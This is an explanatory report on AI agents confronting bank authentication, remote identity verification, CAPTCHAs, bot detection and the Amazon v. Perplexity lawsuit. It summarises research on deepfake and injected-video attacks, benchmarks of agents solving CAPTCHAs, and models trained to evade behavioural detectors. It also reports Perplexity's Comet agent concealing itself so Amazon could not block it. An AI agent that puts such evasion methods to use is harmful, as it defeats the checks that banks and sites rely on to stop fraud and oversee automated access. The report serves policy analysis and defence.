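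The design assumes that a person sees the payment details. If the woman lived in London, her banking app would normally have shown her the furniture maker's name and the amount, £1,800, before the money left, and she could have declined. The same step would stop an agent that has her password but not her phone. An agent that can read her passcodes or operate her phone might pass the check without her. The bank would then have confirmed her credentials without confirming that she agreed to the payment. Under UK law, a record that someone used the customer's credentials does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment.

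The rules do not require a person to approve every payment. They exempt some small payments, recurring payments of the same amount to the same payee, and payments to payees the customer has marked as trusted. Under the British sweeping arrangement, the customer authenticates once and sets a maximum for each payment and for each period. An agent working through a licensed provider could then move money repeatedly and unsupervised, but only within those limits, because the bank holds them and checks each payment against them.

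When a UK customer has not authorised a payment, the bank must normally refund it, and the customer pays at most £35. A customer who was grossly negligent with security details can lose that protection, and a bank might argue that giving a password to an agent was grossly negligent. But if the bank failed to apply strong authentication when the law required it, the customer generally bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently. A bank that lets agents through without strong authentication therefore takes on more of the risk, which gives it a financial reason to require that authentication.

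These rules may become more flexible. In its *National Payments Vision* of November 2024, the UK Treasury planned to move the authentication requirements from legislation into the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which prefers to specify outcomes rather than steps. In January 2026, the FCA opened a review of how AI could change retail financial services. Outcome-based rules could let a bank accept a standing mandate for an agent instead of requiring repeated approvals. Whether this weakened the bank's control over agents would depend on whether it could still see and enforce the mandate's limits.

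### The OCC's guide for examiners

US supervisors have left most of these decisions to the banks. According to Albu, regulators privately welcomed the October restrictions, and officials think the law may need to be clearer about how customers authorise autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong. On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, issued its first guide for examiners on how banks use AI, which it announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC's April guidance on the risks of banks' models had left out generative and agentic AI because both were new and changing quickly.

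In its guide, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A bank may classify its systems by those consequences, by how much decision-making it has handed over and by how closely people supervise the result, giving less weight to technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting.

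The same reasoning applies to a customer's agent. A basic program with the woman's full login could do her more harm than a much better model with read-only access. But the guide is mainly about systems that banks use. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that a bank's plans for detecting and containing failures may also cover external agents that use its channels. That would include an agent signing in as a customer, though a bank can plan for such an agent without being required to refuse it.

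The law firm adds that the guide creates no enforceable standards and that using AI does not change a bank's existing legal obligations. A bank therefore cannot cite the guide to deny a refund that Regulation E requires. Banks typically follow such guidance closely (Schroeder, 2026, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*), so the guide may influence them more than its legal status suggests. An examiner could ask a bank how it would detect and suspend an outside agent that was draining accounts, but the bank would still decide whether to give such agents access.

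## Identity checks against deepfakes and invented people

Even a bank that tightly restricts outside agents can end up serving one if the agent obtains an account in the name of someone who never applied or does not exist. The main obstacle to this is remote identity verification, an online check of an identity document and a selfie. Social networks and government agencies also use it, so its error rates matter beyond banking.

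### What the check consists of

Suppose a woman applies for a bank account on her phone. She photographs her driver's licence, and software checks the image for signs of forgery. She then takes a selfie, which a face-matching program compares with the photo on the licence. A liveness test checks whether the camera is pointing at a living person or at a picture or mask. An active test requires her to do something, such as turn her head, while a passive test only analyses the image. The verification company also compares her name, date of birth and licence number with official records or a database built from them. Once the account is open, the bank monitors how she uses it.

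A good score for face matching does not measure the whole identity check, because passing one stage is little evidence that an applicant would pass the others. For example, a fraudster who puts his own photograph on a forged licence has a living face that matches the document, so only the document check and the database lookup can catch him at the start.

The stages also differ in how well they handle stolen and invented identities. If a thief uses a real woman's details, the database lookup will confirm them, and the bank has to notice that the applicant is not her. She may find out and complain. To help her find out, the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, require verification services to send a notice to a confirmed address or phone number. A synthetic identity combines real and fake personal information to fabricate a person or entity (FinCEN, 2024),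 for example by pairing a genuine Social Security number with an invented name. The face may match the document perfectly, because the same fraudster made both, and there may be nobody to complain. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* recommends comparing the details with authoritative records, including death records.

The way a fake reaches the bank also affects how it can be detected. In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a printed photo, a screen or a mask. In an injection attack, someone feeds a false image or video into the data stream, bypassing the camera. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of document fraud, explains that injected documents may carry none of the traces that printing and re-photographing leave. Detection software then has to find inconsistencies in the content of the image.

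An AI agent can't appear before a camera or hold up a licence, so without a human helper it would have to inject both the document and the selfie digitally. Tests in which people hold fakes up to a camera are therefore weak evidence of how well identity checks would stop agents.

### The US government's trial

The most extensive independent results come from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) held in 2025. DHS tested face matching, document checks and liveness detection separately and published the results without naming the vendors.

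Face matching did best. DHS tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten met all of its minimum standards, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, but three of the 16 failed to recognise genuine people more than half the time. On the median system, false matches were 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the real person. They may still be rare, since the starting rate can be tiny. One vendor, Shufti, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 attempts by similar-looking impostors.

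Document checks did much worse. Of seven systems, five accepted too many fakes and four rejected too many genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Only one met the minimum standard for both. The documents were all American, so the results may not apply to passports or foreign identity cards.

The liveness trial covered 18 systems, 645 volunteers and three models of phone. Paravision (2026), a vendor that did well in it, describes attacks ranging from printouts to masks and specialised hardware. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported that eight of the 12 passive systems admitted enough genuine people, but only one stopped enough fakes. Of the six active systems, two admitted enough genuine people and three stopped enough fakes.

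The figures for individual systems show how little one error rate says about the other.

| System in the DHS trial | Fakes accepted | Genuine people or documents rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Document check 5 | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Document check 4 | Over 10% | Over 97% |
| Active liveness test 2 | 0% | About 6% |
| Active liveness test 5 | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Passive liveness test 9 | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |

Document check 4 rejected nearly every genuine licence but still accepted more than one in ten fakes, so a gatekeeper that rejects many applicants is not necessarily hard to fool.

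Liveness detection products also vary so much that a bank's claim to use one means very little on its own. In an earlier round of DHS tests, four systems stopped every attack while another missed 88% of printouts and screens, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Anyone assessing a bank would want to know which product it uses and at what settings. Vendors with good results tend to identify themselves, and the others can stay anonymous.

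For agents, the largest gap is injected media, such as a video that bypasses the camera. Paravision's list of attack types in the liveness trial doesn't include it, so even a system that stopped every attack in the laboratory might fail against it.

### Tests with injected video

*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) reports a small Czech experiment in which six volunteers completed 108 verification sessions. The volunteers appeared as themselves in 36 sessions. In the other 72, the researchers injected video in which software replaced the volunteer's face with someone else's as they moved. The verification system prompted volunteers to make random gestures and checked the resulting image for flaws.

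The detector missed two of the attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the genuine sessions (11.1%). When people moved instead of holding still, its chance of rating a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session rose from 88% to 99%. Some gestures helped more than others, and one type gave worse results than holding still against one of the two face-swapping tools. Gestures that exposed older fakes may therefore need replacing as the tools improve.

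The experiment used six people and two tools, so these percentages could easily be quite different in a bank. It does show that injected video can be detected at least some of the time, but the checks also turn away real customers. NIST states that all types of remote identity proofing, including video calls with a trained employee, are in some way vulnerable to injection and forged media. It also says that liveness tests make the attack harder but do not cover every case.

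Other researchers are looking for evidence beyond the image itself. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) uses a phone's motion sensors to judge whether someone is really holding the phone up to take a selfie. Its simulated attacks provide a first benchmark but don't fully test the method against injection attacks.

### What the error rates mean for 10,000 applicants

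Even a good identity check can produce more false alarms than catches when fraud is rare. If 100 of 10,000 account applicants are fraudulent, a check that catches 95% of the frauds and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine applicants will catch 95 frauds and flag 198 genuine applicants.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

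About two-thirds of the 293 people the check flags are genuine. If the bank refuses them all, it loses 198 genuine customers. If it reviews them by hand, its staff will see about two genuine applicants for every fraudster. If it lets them all try again and the second attempt has the same error rates, nearly all the genuine applicants will get in, but so will about five more fraudsters, doubling the number who succeed.

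The 2% is also optimistic for some conditions. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026), sponsored by DHS, tested nine commercial liveness systems on 634 volunteers. In office lighting, seven of the nine kept wrongful rejections below 3% on every phone. In low light only one did, and another rejected 66% of genuine users on one model of phone. The paper's statistical model predicts that a typical system's wrongful rejections would rise from 1.4% in office light to 2.8% when people use the app without help, and to 5.4% in low light. At 5.4%, the bank in the example would flag about 535 genuine applicants to catch the same 95 frauds.

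Howard and colleagues measured only wrongful rejections, so their results don't show which systems stop attackers. But they point out that businesses may respond to rejected customers by loosening the settings, which lets more fakes through even in good light. The bank hears from the 198 people it wrongly flagged, but the five frauds who passed have reason to keep quiet. A low rejection rate can mean that a system is accurate or that it is lenient, and finding out which requires testing it with fakes at the same settings.

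### Deepfakes in account opening

FinCEN's 2024 alert shows that some of these attacks work. Banks had reported more suspected deepfakes since 2023, many involving altered or AI-generated identity documents. Criminals had opened accounts with fraudulent identities that banks suspected were made with generative AI, and used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds. FinCEN gave no total or success rate, and its evidence includes banks' reports of suspicious activity, which omit any fakes that nobody noticed.

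Banks often found the fakes when they re-examined documents they had already accepted. Sometimes the photograph matched an image in an online gallery of AI-generated faces. In other cases account activity prompted the review, such as money leaving a new account as soon as it arrived. Monitoring can therefore catch fakes that an identity check missed, though often after some harm has occurred.

A second alert, from FinCEN (2026), warned banks in July about fraud rings that use stolen and fraudulent identities to obtain federal student aid. Orrick's *FinCEN alerts financial institutions of fraud schemes targeting federal student aid programs* (2026) reports that some of the fraudsters allegedly used AI to generate synthetic identities and complete coursework. If so, AI also helped false students appear active after enrolment, when monitoring should have caught the fraud.

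Vendors publish more dramatic numbers. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) reports a finding by Entrust, which sells identity checks, that deepfake detections rose 165% in a year. The rise could come from more attacks or better detection, and the figure does not measure how many fakes passed.

### US and EU requirements

The US identification rule for banks does not require a selfie or set a maximum error rate. FinCEN describes live video or audio checks as a best practice. NIST's guidelines are much more specific, but they are not a rule for banks. They allow document software to accept at most 10% of fakes and reject at most 10% of genuine documents, a standard that document check 5 in the DHS trial would fail. Face matching may confuse two people at most once in 10,000 comparisons. The system must accept fewer than 7% of attempts to impersonate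 someone by showing the camera a fake. NIST also requires technical controls and analysis of submitted images to counter injection, but sets no maximum error rate for it.

In the EU, money-laundering law requires banks to verify customers' identities using reliable and independent sources. The European Banking Authority's guidelines on remote onboarding call for a liveness test when no employee takes part. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* notes that a European standard for identity proofing, ETSI TS 119 461, requires independent testing of defences against injected biometrics. That standard is for providers of trust services, such as electronic signatures, so a bank's own checks may not meet it.

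*New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks* (Jakimenko, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act lacks needed rules on identity verification. Jakimenko founded a company that detects deepfakes and would benefit from such rules. The Act's list of high-risk biometric uses does exclude systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. But banks still have to meet the money-laundering rules, so the gap is in the AI Act and not in EU law as a whole.

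### An agent with no human behind the camera

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who use AI tools. FinCEN describes criminals who use these tools to generate documents and open accounts, but does not mention agents acting alone. In the Czech experiment, a volunteer performed the gestures for every fake face, and the software copied them onto it. The identity check's failures therefore do not show that an agent could have responded to the same instructions by itself.

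To pass the whole process alone, an agent would have to obtain or invent personal details that pass a database check, produce a convincing document, generate a live face that follows instructions, and keep the account from attracting attention. AI tools already help with several of these steps, but there is little evidence that one agent can complete all of them at a real bank. This leaves the risk uncertain but doesn't rule it out, because banks and researchers have mostly looked for human fraudsters, and an investigator who found a false account would not necessarily learn whether a person or an agent had filled in the application.

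Agents could open more fraudulent accounts by submitting more applications, even before they get better than people at any single step. At the example's 5% failure rate, 1,000 fraudulent applications would yield about 50 accounts. Disrupts' *Fintech built its front door around a face* reports that one fraudster using deepfakes opened 46 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. The article is based on Jakimenko's account, so it is weak evidence of how common such cases are, but it shows why a low failure rate is not very reassuring if one attacker can keep trying. NIST requires verification services to defend against automated enrolment, for instance with bot detection, and suggests recognising devices that apply repeatedly. Any gatekeeper could usefully check how many applications it would accept from the same device, address or face before somebody investigated.

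### Chips, wallets and visits to a branch

A bank can verify a passport by its chip instead of judging a picture. The chip holds the owner's details and photograph with a digital signature from the issuing government, and any change to the data makes the signature invalid. A better image generator does not help forge that signature. NIST reserves its strongest grade of evidence for documents with this kind of protection. The chip does not show who is holding the passport, so the bank also needs a face match and a liveness test to catch someone using a stolen one. Ordinary US driver's licences have no such chip, so a bank that accepts them in place of passports lets fraudsters avoid the chip check.

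Digital identity wallets apply the same idea to a phone. They are apps that hold signed credentials, such as a mobile driver's licence, which the owner unlocks the app to share. The bank no longer has to inspect a photograph of a document. Getting a credential for an invented person would require deceiving its issuer, which is probably harder than deceiving the weakest bank, but the credential would then work at many banks. An unattached agent with no wallet could not present a credential. An agent that controls its owner's unlocked phone might be able to, and the bank would then learn whose wallet it was but not whether the owner had agreed to the application.

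The EU's 2024 digital identity regulation gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer identity wallets and banks about another year to accept them. Customers don't have to use the wallets, so banks will need to keep other ways of proving identity, and an attacker can choose among them.

In-person checks are the greatest obstacle to an agent acting alone, because it has no body. An employee can handle the document, compare the face directly and look for a mask, and no one can inject a video into a face-to-face meeting. A human fraudster can still bring a good forgery, and an agent might find a person willing to go in its place. But each attempt then takes somebody's time and exposes them to arrest, so nobody could make 1,000 applications as easily as software can. In-person checks also burden honest customers, especially those who live far from a branch or have difficulty travelling.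 A bank could reduce that burden by requiring a visit only when the online check raises a doubt. In the example, that would mean 293 visits instead of 10,000, but the bank would never ask the five fraudsters who passed online to come in.

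## CAPTCHAs and bot detection

Agents also need access to websites, and many sites try to keep software out regardless of whom it works for. Their oldest tool is the CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. AI models now solve many of these puzzles, but a site can still reject a visitor who answers correctly, because it may also assess the visitor's device, network address, browsing history and movements on the page.

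### From distorted text to hidden scores

CAPTCHAs date from the late 1990s, according to Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?*. Early ones showed distorted words that the text-reading software of the time could not read. As that software improved, sites turned to photographs. Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009 and had visitors pick out traffic lights or bicycles from a grid of street pictures. In 2014 it released reCAPTCHA v2, which puts a checkbox in front of the grid. Visitors whose behaviour seems normal only have to tick the box, and the rest get the pictures. The next version, reCAPTCHA v3, has no puzzle. It gives each visit a score between 0 and 1, and the site decides how to handle low scores.

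By 2016, researchers could solve reCAPTCHA v2's picture puzzles automatically about 70% of the time. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) raised that to 100% with an image-recognition model trained on about 14,000 labelled pictures. Here 100% means that the bot always got through eventually, typically after about ten puzzles, which is about as many as people needed.

The same experiments showed that passing reCAPTCHA depended on more than solving the puzzles. When the bot kept returning from one network address, its first 20 runs went smoothly. On the 21st, reCAPTCHA kept producing new puzzles, and the researchers gave up after about 200. The bot could recognise images as well as before, but it had visited too often. Plesner and colleagues also found evidence that reCAPTCHA relied heavily on browsing history and on cookies, small files that sites use to recognise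 a returning browser.

### Right answers and rejected visits

In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial CAPTCHA-solving services, some of them probably using paid human workers, on login pages they had set up behind four widely used defences. All seven passed reCAPTCHA v2 in every one of 100 trials. Against v3, they succeeded 23% of the time on average, and the best succeeded 63% of the time. A service can supply the answer to a puzzle, but v3 scores the visit itself, and a visit that starts on the service's own computers has little history behind it.

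The hidden score (v3) is also the more common defence. Ousat and colleagues examined the landing pages of 350,174 popular sites and found at least one of the four defences on 35,786 of them. About two-thirds of those used v3 and a quarter used v2. The true numbers are higher, since sites often put these checks on sign-up or checkout pages. A site that uses v3 may block a visitor with a low score, show a puzzle, ask for a further sign-in step or do nothing, so finding v3 on a page does not show that the site refuses anyone.

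The researchers then tested unmodified AI agents. Only one passed reCAPTCHA v3 consistently, and it ran in a person's everyday browser, where that person was already signed in. In later trials, changing the AI model affected how often the agent completed the form, but every completed form received a high score. The browser's existing history and signed-in session therefore mattered more to v3 than the model's capability. Cloudflare's Turnstile, which also usually works without a puzzle, depended more on how the agent operated the browser, so a good browsing history did not help every agent pass it.

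This gives an agent with a principal a large advantage. The man whose agent was shopping for a printer has probably used his browser for years, and the agent benefits from that record, although its way of clicking may still reveal that it is a bot. An unattached agent with a new browser has no record. That disadvantage may not last. Ousat and colleagues point out that a site can only trust signals that ordinary people produce easily, so attackers can acquire them too. In their tests, a browser that had earned trust could be reused repeatedly at no extra cost.

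### The HLL benchmark

Picture puzzles still matter because many sites use them as a second check. Song, Su and colleagues published the most detailed test of general-purpose agents on these puzzles, *HLL* (Humanity's Last Line of Verification), in June 2026. It covers ten families of puzzle, including distorted text, sliders, jigsaws, arithmetic, and icons to click in a given order. Each of the eight models tested saw the page, clicked or dragged, saw the result, and continued until it submitted an answer or ran out of time or steps.

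The researchers varied the conditions in three ways. They surrounded the puzzle with ordinary web content and decoy buttons, they made five of the families harder, and for eight families they checked the solving process as well as the answer. The table gives average success rates in per cent. Its last two columns cover the same eight families, so the difference between those columns comes from the process check.

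| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Answer checked | Answer and process checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 24.0 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 37.0 | 65.8 | 26.3 |
| Grok 4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 9.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 6.0 | 29.6 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 2.5 |
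| GLM-5V | 16.2 | 16.2 | 4.0 | 10.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

Page clutter reduced solve rates less than puzzle difficulty did. In the five puzzle families that had a harder version, Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 62% of the harder ones. GPT-5.4's average hardly changed on cluttered pages, although its score rose from 68.5% to 100% on sliders and fell from 61.5% to 26% on a board puzzle.

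The process check lowered the leading models' scores the most. Its rules differ by puzzle. In a jigsaw, the piece must move across the screen instead of jumping into place. In puzzles with several targets, the clicks must not all land in suspiciously similar spots. Claude Opus 4.6 restored scrambled pictures 96.5% of the time when only the answer counted, but never when the process counted too. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score under these rules, at 45%.

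These process rules are simpler than a commercial site's bot detection, which Song and colleagues do not claim to reproduce. A comparison among models also can't show how many people the rules would reject. The averages give every puzzle family equal weight, whereas a real site uses one or two. Distorted text would rarely have stopped the five leading models, which read it correctly at least 97% of the time. Ordered icons would have stopped even Claude Opus 4.6 nearly half the time.

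Developers have since replaced the leading models with stronger ones, so HLL's scores no longer measure the best agents.

### Newer tests and specialised solvers

A newer test, *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, September 2026), used 4,000 puzzles of 20 types. Two human annotators succeeded 94.1% of the time, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 49.4% and 69.2%. Those models are no longer the strongest either, so their scores are best treated as a minimum for current agents.

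The 20 types come from an earlier benchmark, *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, May 2025), on which the best agent at the time solved 40% and people solved 93.3%. The gap between people and machines has clearly narrowed since then, though the comparison is rough because the individual puzzles and the way agents interact with them have changed.

Much of the remaining gap seems to come from a lack of training on these puzzles. Zhang and colleagues started with a small open model that solved only 11.4% of them, largely because it often failed to submit an answer. After training on the same 20 types of puzzle, it solved 71.7%, slightly more than the best of the three much larger commercial models.

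*CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a specialised solver called ReCAP. It solved 84.2% of 1,000 new puzzles, compared with 56.8% for GPT-5.4, 59.9% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 39.3% for ReCAP's base model. The comparison favours ReCAP, which had trained on puzzles of the same seven types from the same generator. On 26 types from real CAPTCHA companies, without further training, it solved 74% of reCAPTCHA v2 puzzles and every puzzle of one other type, but none of a third type, a board game from the company GeeTest. A site can therefore gain some time by switching to an unfamiliar puzzle, until somebody trains a solver on it.

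Most of these benchmarks give rare and common puzzles equal weight. In *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by identifying the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 websites, sorting them into 18 categories, and simulating a visitor who follows links at random to estimate how often each category would turn up. When results were weighted by these estimates, a small model they trained for the purpose scored 9.4% higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the runner-up.

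The weighting makes the score more realistic, but only for an agent that browses without a particular task. An agent trying to open an account or buy a printer goes straight to sign-up or checkout pages, which may have different defences. The score also leaves out sites that never show a puzzle, which were the majority in the survey by Ousat and colleagues.

New puzzles can look much stronger than old ones. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (February 2026) reports a set that people passed 98.8% of the time and the best agent only 5.9%. Part of that gap may come from Browser Use, the software that connected the models to the browser. Zhang and colleagues note that Browser Use cannot make some of the fine movements that puzzles require, and that every agent built on it scored zero on six of the 18 categories in MirrorCAPTCHA. An agent with better controls might do better on the new puzzles without being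 more intelligent.

Retries also make a weak solver more effective than its first-attempt success rate suggests. *COGNITION* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that seven model set-ups solved 42.3% of puzzles on average at the first attempt. If an agent solves each puzzle with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving at least one in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 42.3%, three attempts give an 81% chance. Even at 5.9%, ten attempts give about 46%. A limit on attempts can therefore matter as much as the puzzle's difficulty.

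An agent may also score low because it refuses to attempt the task. Perplexity's Comet browser declined to fill in the login forms in every trial by Ousat and colleagues, citing concerns about bypassing authentication. That restraint comes from the agent's developer, so a site cannot count on other agents having it.

### Detecting agents by how they act

When an agent can produce the right answer, a site can examine how it got there. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compares 97 people with agents running GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 short tasks. One was an ordinary CAPTCHA, and the others came from psychology. In one psychology task, the player repeatedly draws from four decks of cards, two of which pay well at first but lose money over time. The output is the player's final winnings, while the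 process includes how often they switch decks after a loss and how much they explore at the start.

On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents scored about as well as people. Given one random person and one random agent, a detector using only the scores on those tasks would pick out the agent 55% of the time, barely better than chance. With the process data, it would do so 88% of the time.

Three of the paper's four authors work for Roundtable, a company that sells a behavioural detector called Proof of Human, so they have an interest in this result. Other work supports the general idea. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that agents tend to scroll in jumps and that mouse movement is among the strongest signs for distinguishing them from people. In *CogArena* (2026), four models reproduced some human patterns in psychological experiments and missed others. The results varied between tasks and even between sessions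 of the same task, so a detector relying on a single sign would be unreliable.

Rmus and colleagues found that stronger models were less able to pass for human on three of their tasks. They measured the average distance between a model's behaviour and people's, in standard deviations, where zero would be a perfect match. A small open model with 1.5 billion parameters was 0.86 away, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.07, GPT-5 was 1.36 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.65.

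Four models and three tasks are too few to establish a general rule, and the paper gives reason to doubt that size or ability is the cause. Centaur, a much larger model trained on 10.7 million human decisions, was only 0.44 away. Models seem to act like people when trained to, and developers of ordinary agents have little reason to train them that way. A more capable agent will not necessarily get past a behavioural check on its own, but its developer could train it to.

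The same researchers tested that possibility by training models to match the behaviour that their detector measured. The detector classified at most 20% of sessions by ordinary leading models as human. For the specially trained models, the figure averaged 66% across model sizes and reached 90.5% for the best. That average fell to 39% when the detector measured other aspects of the same task, and to 20% on different tasks. A site should therefore be harder to deceive if it keeps changing its tasks and keeps what it measures private, although attackers can still learn from being refused.

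The signals that reveal an AI agent may have little to do with its model's reasoning. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) found that two signals were necessary for detection: how often the page registered mouse movement and how little the length of clicks varied. The paper had started from the hypothesis that agents follow a recognisable cycle, pausing while the model reads the page and plans, then acting in a burst. The two necessary signals, however, come mainly from the software that operates the browser, and improving that software could remove such signals without any change to the model.

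In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) built an agent to avoid detection. It got past every check in their own benchmark, although the timing between its actions might still identify it as a bot.

Some of this research aims to tell agents apart instead of just blocking them. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that agents with different designs leave different mouse and keyboard patterns, and *CAPTA* (2026) uses a CAPTCHA to identify the AI model behind an agent. A marketplace could use such methods to admit one company's agents and refuse another's, but it would still not know who had sent an agent or what that person had authorised.

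Commercial comparisons need particular care. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tested five detectors on 150 automated sessions each. The detectors caught between 33% and 87% of the sessions, and Roundtable's own product caught the most. The company did not measure how often the detectors flagged real people, so a detector that flagged every visitor would have scored 100%. It also used bots in their default settings instead of agents built to evade detection.

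### The cost to people

As with identity checks, stricter settings stop more agents but also turn away more people. The CaptchaArena results show how bad this trade-off can be. Suppose a ticket seller has 10,000 human visitors and 1,000 agents in a day. The humans solve its puzzle as often as CaptchaArena's human annotators did, and the agents solve it as often as the best commercial model did.

| | People turned away | Agents turned away |
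|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 590 of 10,000 | 308 of 1,000 |
| Two attempts | 35 of 10,000 | 95 of 1,000 |

With one attempt, the seller loses almost two customers for every agent it stops. A second attempt lets most of those customers through, but it also lets in more than 90% of the agents. These figures assume that the two attempts are independent and that customers are as good at puzzles as two people who worked on a CAPTCHA study. The second assumption probably makes the puzzle look better than it is.

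Hidden scores spare most visitors a puzzle but can leave the others with no way to prove they are human. Plesner and colleagues warn that people without a convincing browsing history may be locked out of services they need. This could happen to someone who has a new phone or who regularly deletes cookies for privacy. Many sites therefore fall back on reCAPTCHA v2 when the hidden check is inconclusive. An agent with a poor score may then get a picture puzzle, which it has a good chance of solving.

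CAPTCHAs can discriminate against disabled people, particularly those with visual disabilities, according to Live Science. A blind visitor cannot pick bicycles out of a photograph, so Google offers an audio version of reCAPTCHA v2. But the audio version also gave software another way in. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of how people cope with reCAPTCHA v2, cites an automated system that solved it 85% of the time, in about five seconds.

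Behavioural detection doesn't require visitors to solve a picture puzzle, but it may still block people with disabilities. *Whose Agent Are You?* found that most agents use the keyboard much more than the mouse. So do many blind people, who navigate with a keyboard and a screen reader, a program that reads the screen aloud. People with a tremor or limited use of their hands may also move a mouse in unusual ways. A detector trained only on "human" behaviour from people without disabilities could mistake these visitors for software. Average error rates can hide this, because a detector that wrongly flags 1% of all visitors might flag a far larger share of those who use a screen reader.

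A site could offer people whom its checks reject another way in, such as a code sent by email or a call to customer service. An agent needs to pass only the easier of the two routes, so a test of how well the site keeps agents out should cover both.

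## Whether a platform may refuse an authorised agent

A website that detects an agent must decide whether to allow it. The user may have authorised the agent by giving it a login, even though the site's terms forbid the agent's access. *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a US lawsuit over an AI assistant that shops inside customers' Amazon accounts, is the main test so far of whether the user's permission is enough.

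A platform can refuse an agent by blocking it with software or by asking a court to order the agent's developer to stay off the platform. The appeals court's August 2026 ruling made such an order harder to get under two anti-hacking laws, but it did not require Amazon to serve any agent.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer, much as Google Chrome does, and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Suppose a user who is signed in to Amazon asks the Assistant to find a printer there. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the browser fetches a page from Amazon, and the Assistant sends a screenshot of it to Perplexity's servers. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the page, which the Assistant carries out in the browser. In this account, Amazon's servers communicate only with the user's browser.

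Browsers send websites a short line of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the browser. Perplexity declined to use a string that would reveal when the Assistant was active and so let Amazon block it. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. It later tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, but Comet continued to shop there. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California.

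### The injunction of March 9, 2026

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and on a similar Californian law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a company bringing this kind of CFAA suit must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information by doing so, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

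The 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* seemed to favour Amazon. Facebook users had voluntarily shared their logins with Power Ventures. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access, and that continuing to access Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter violated the CFAA.

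Judge Maxine Chesney applied this precedent to Comet and found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken both laws, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The customers' consent did not change her conclusion, because Amazon had not consented. She issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, that barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect.

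### Why the court held that the user accesses Amazon

On August 4, 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges lifted the injunction. They decided that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, so Perplexity probably had not violated the CFAA. They did not decide that a customer's permission outweighs Amazon's refusal.

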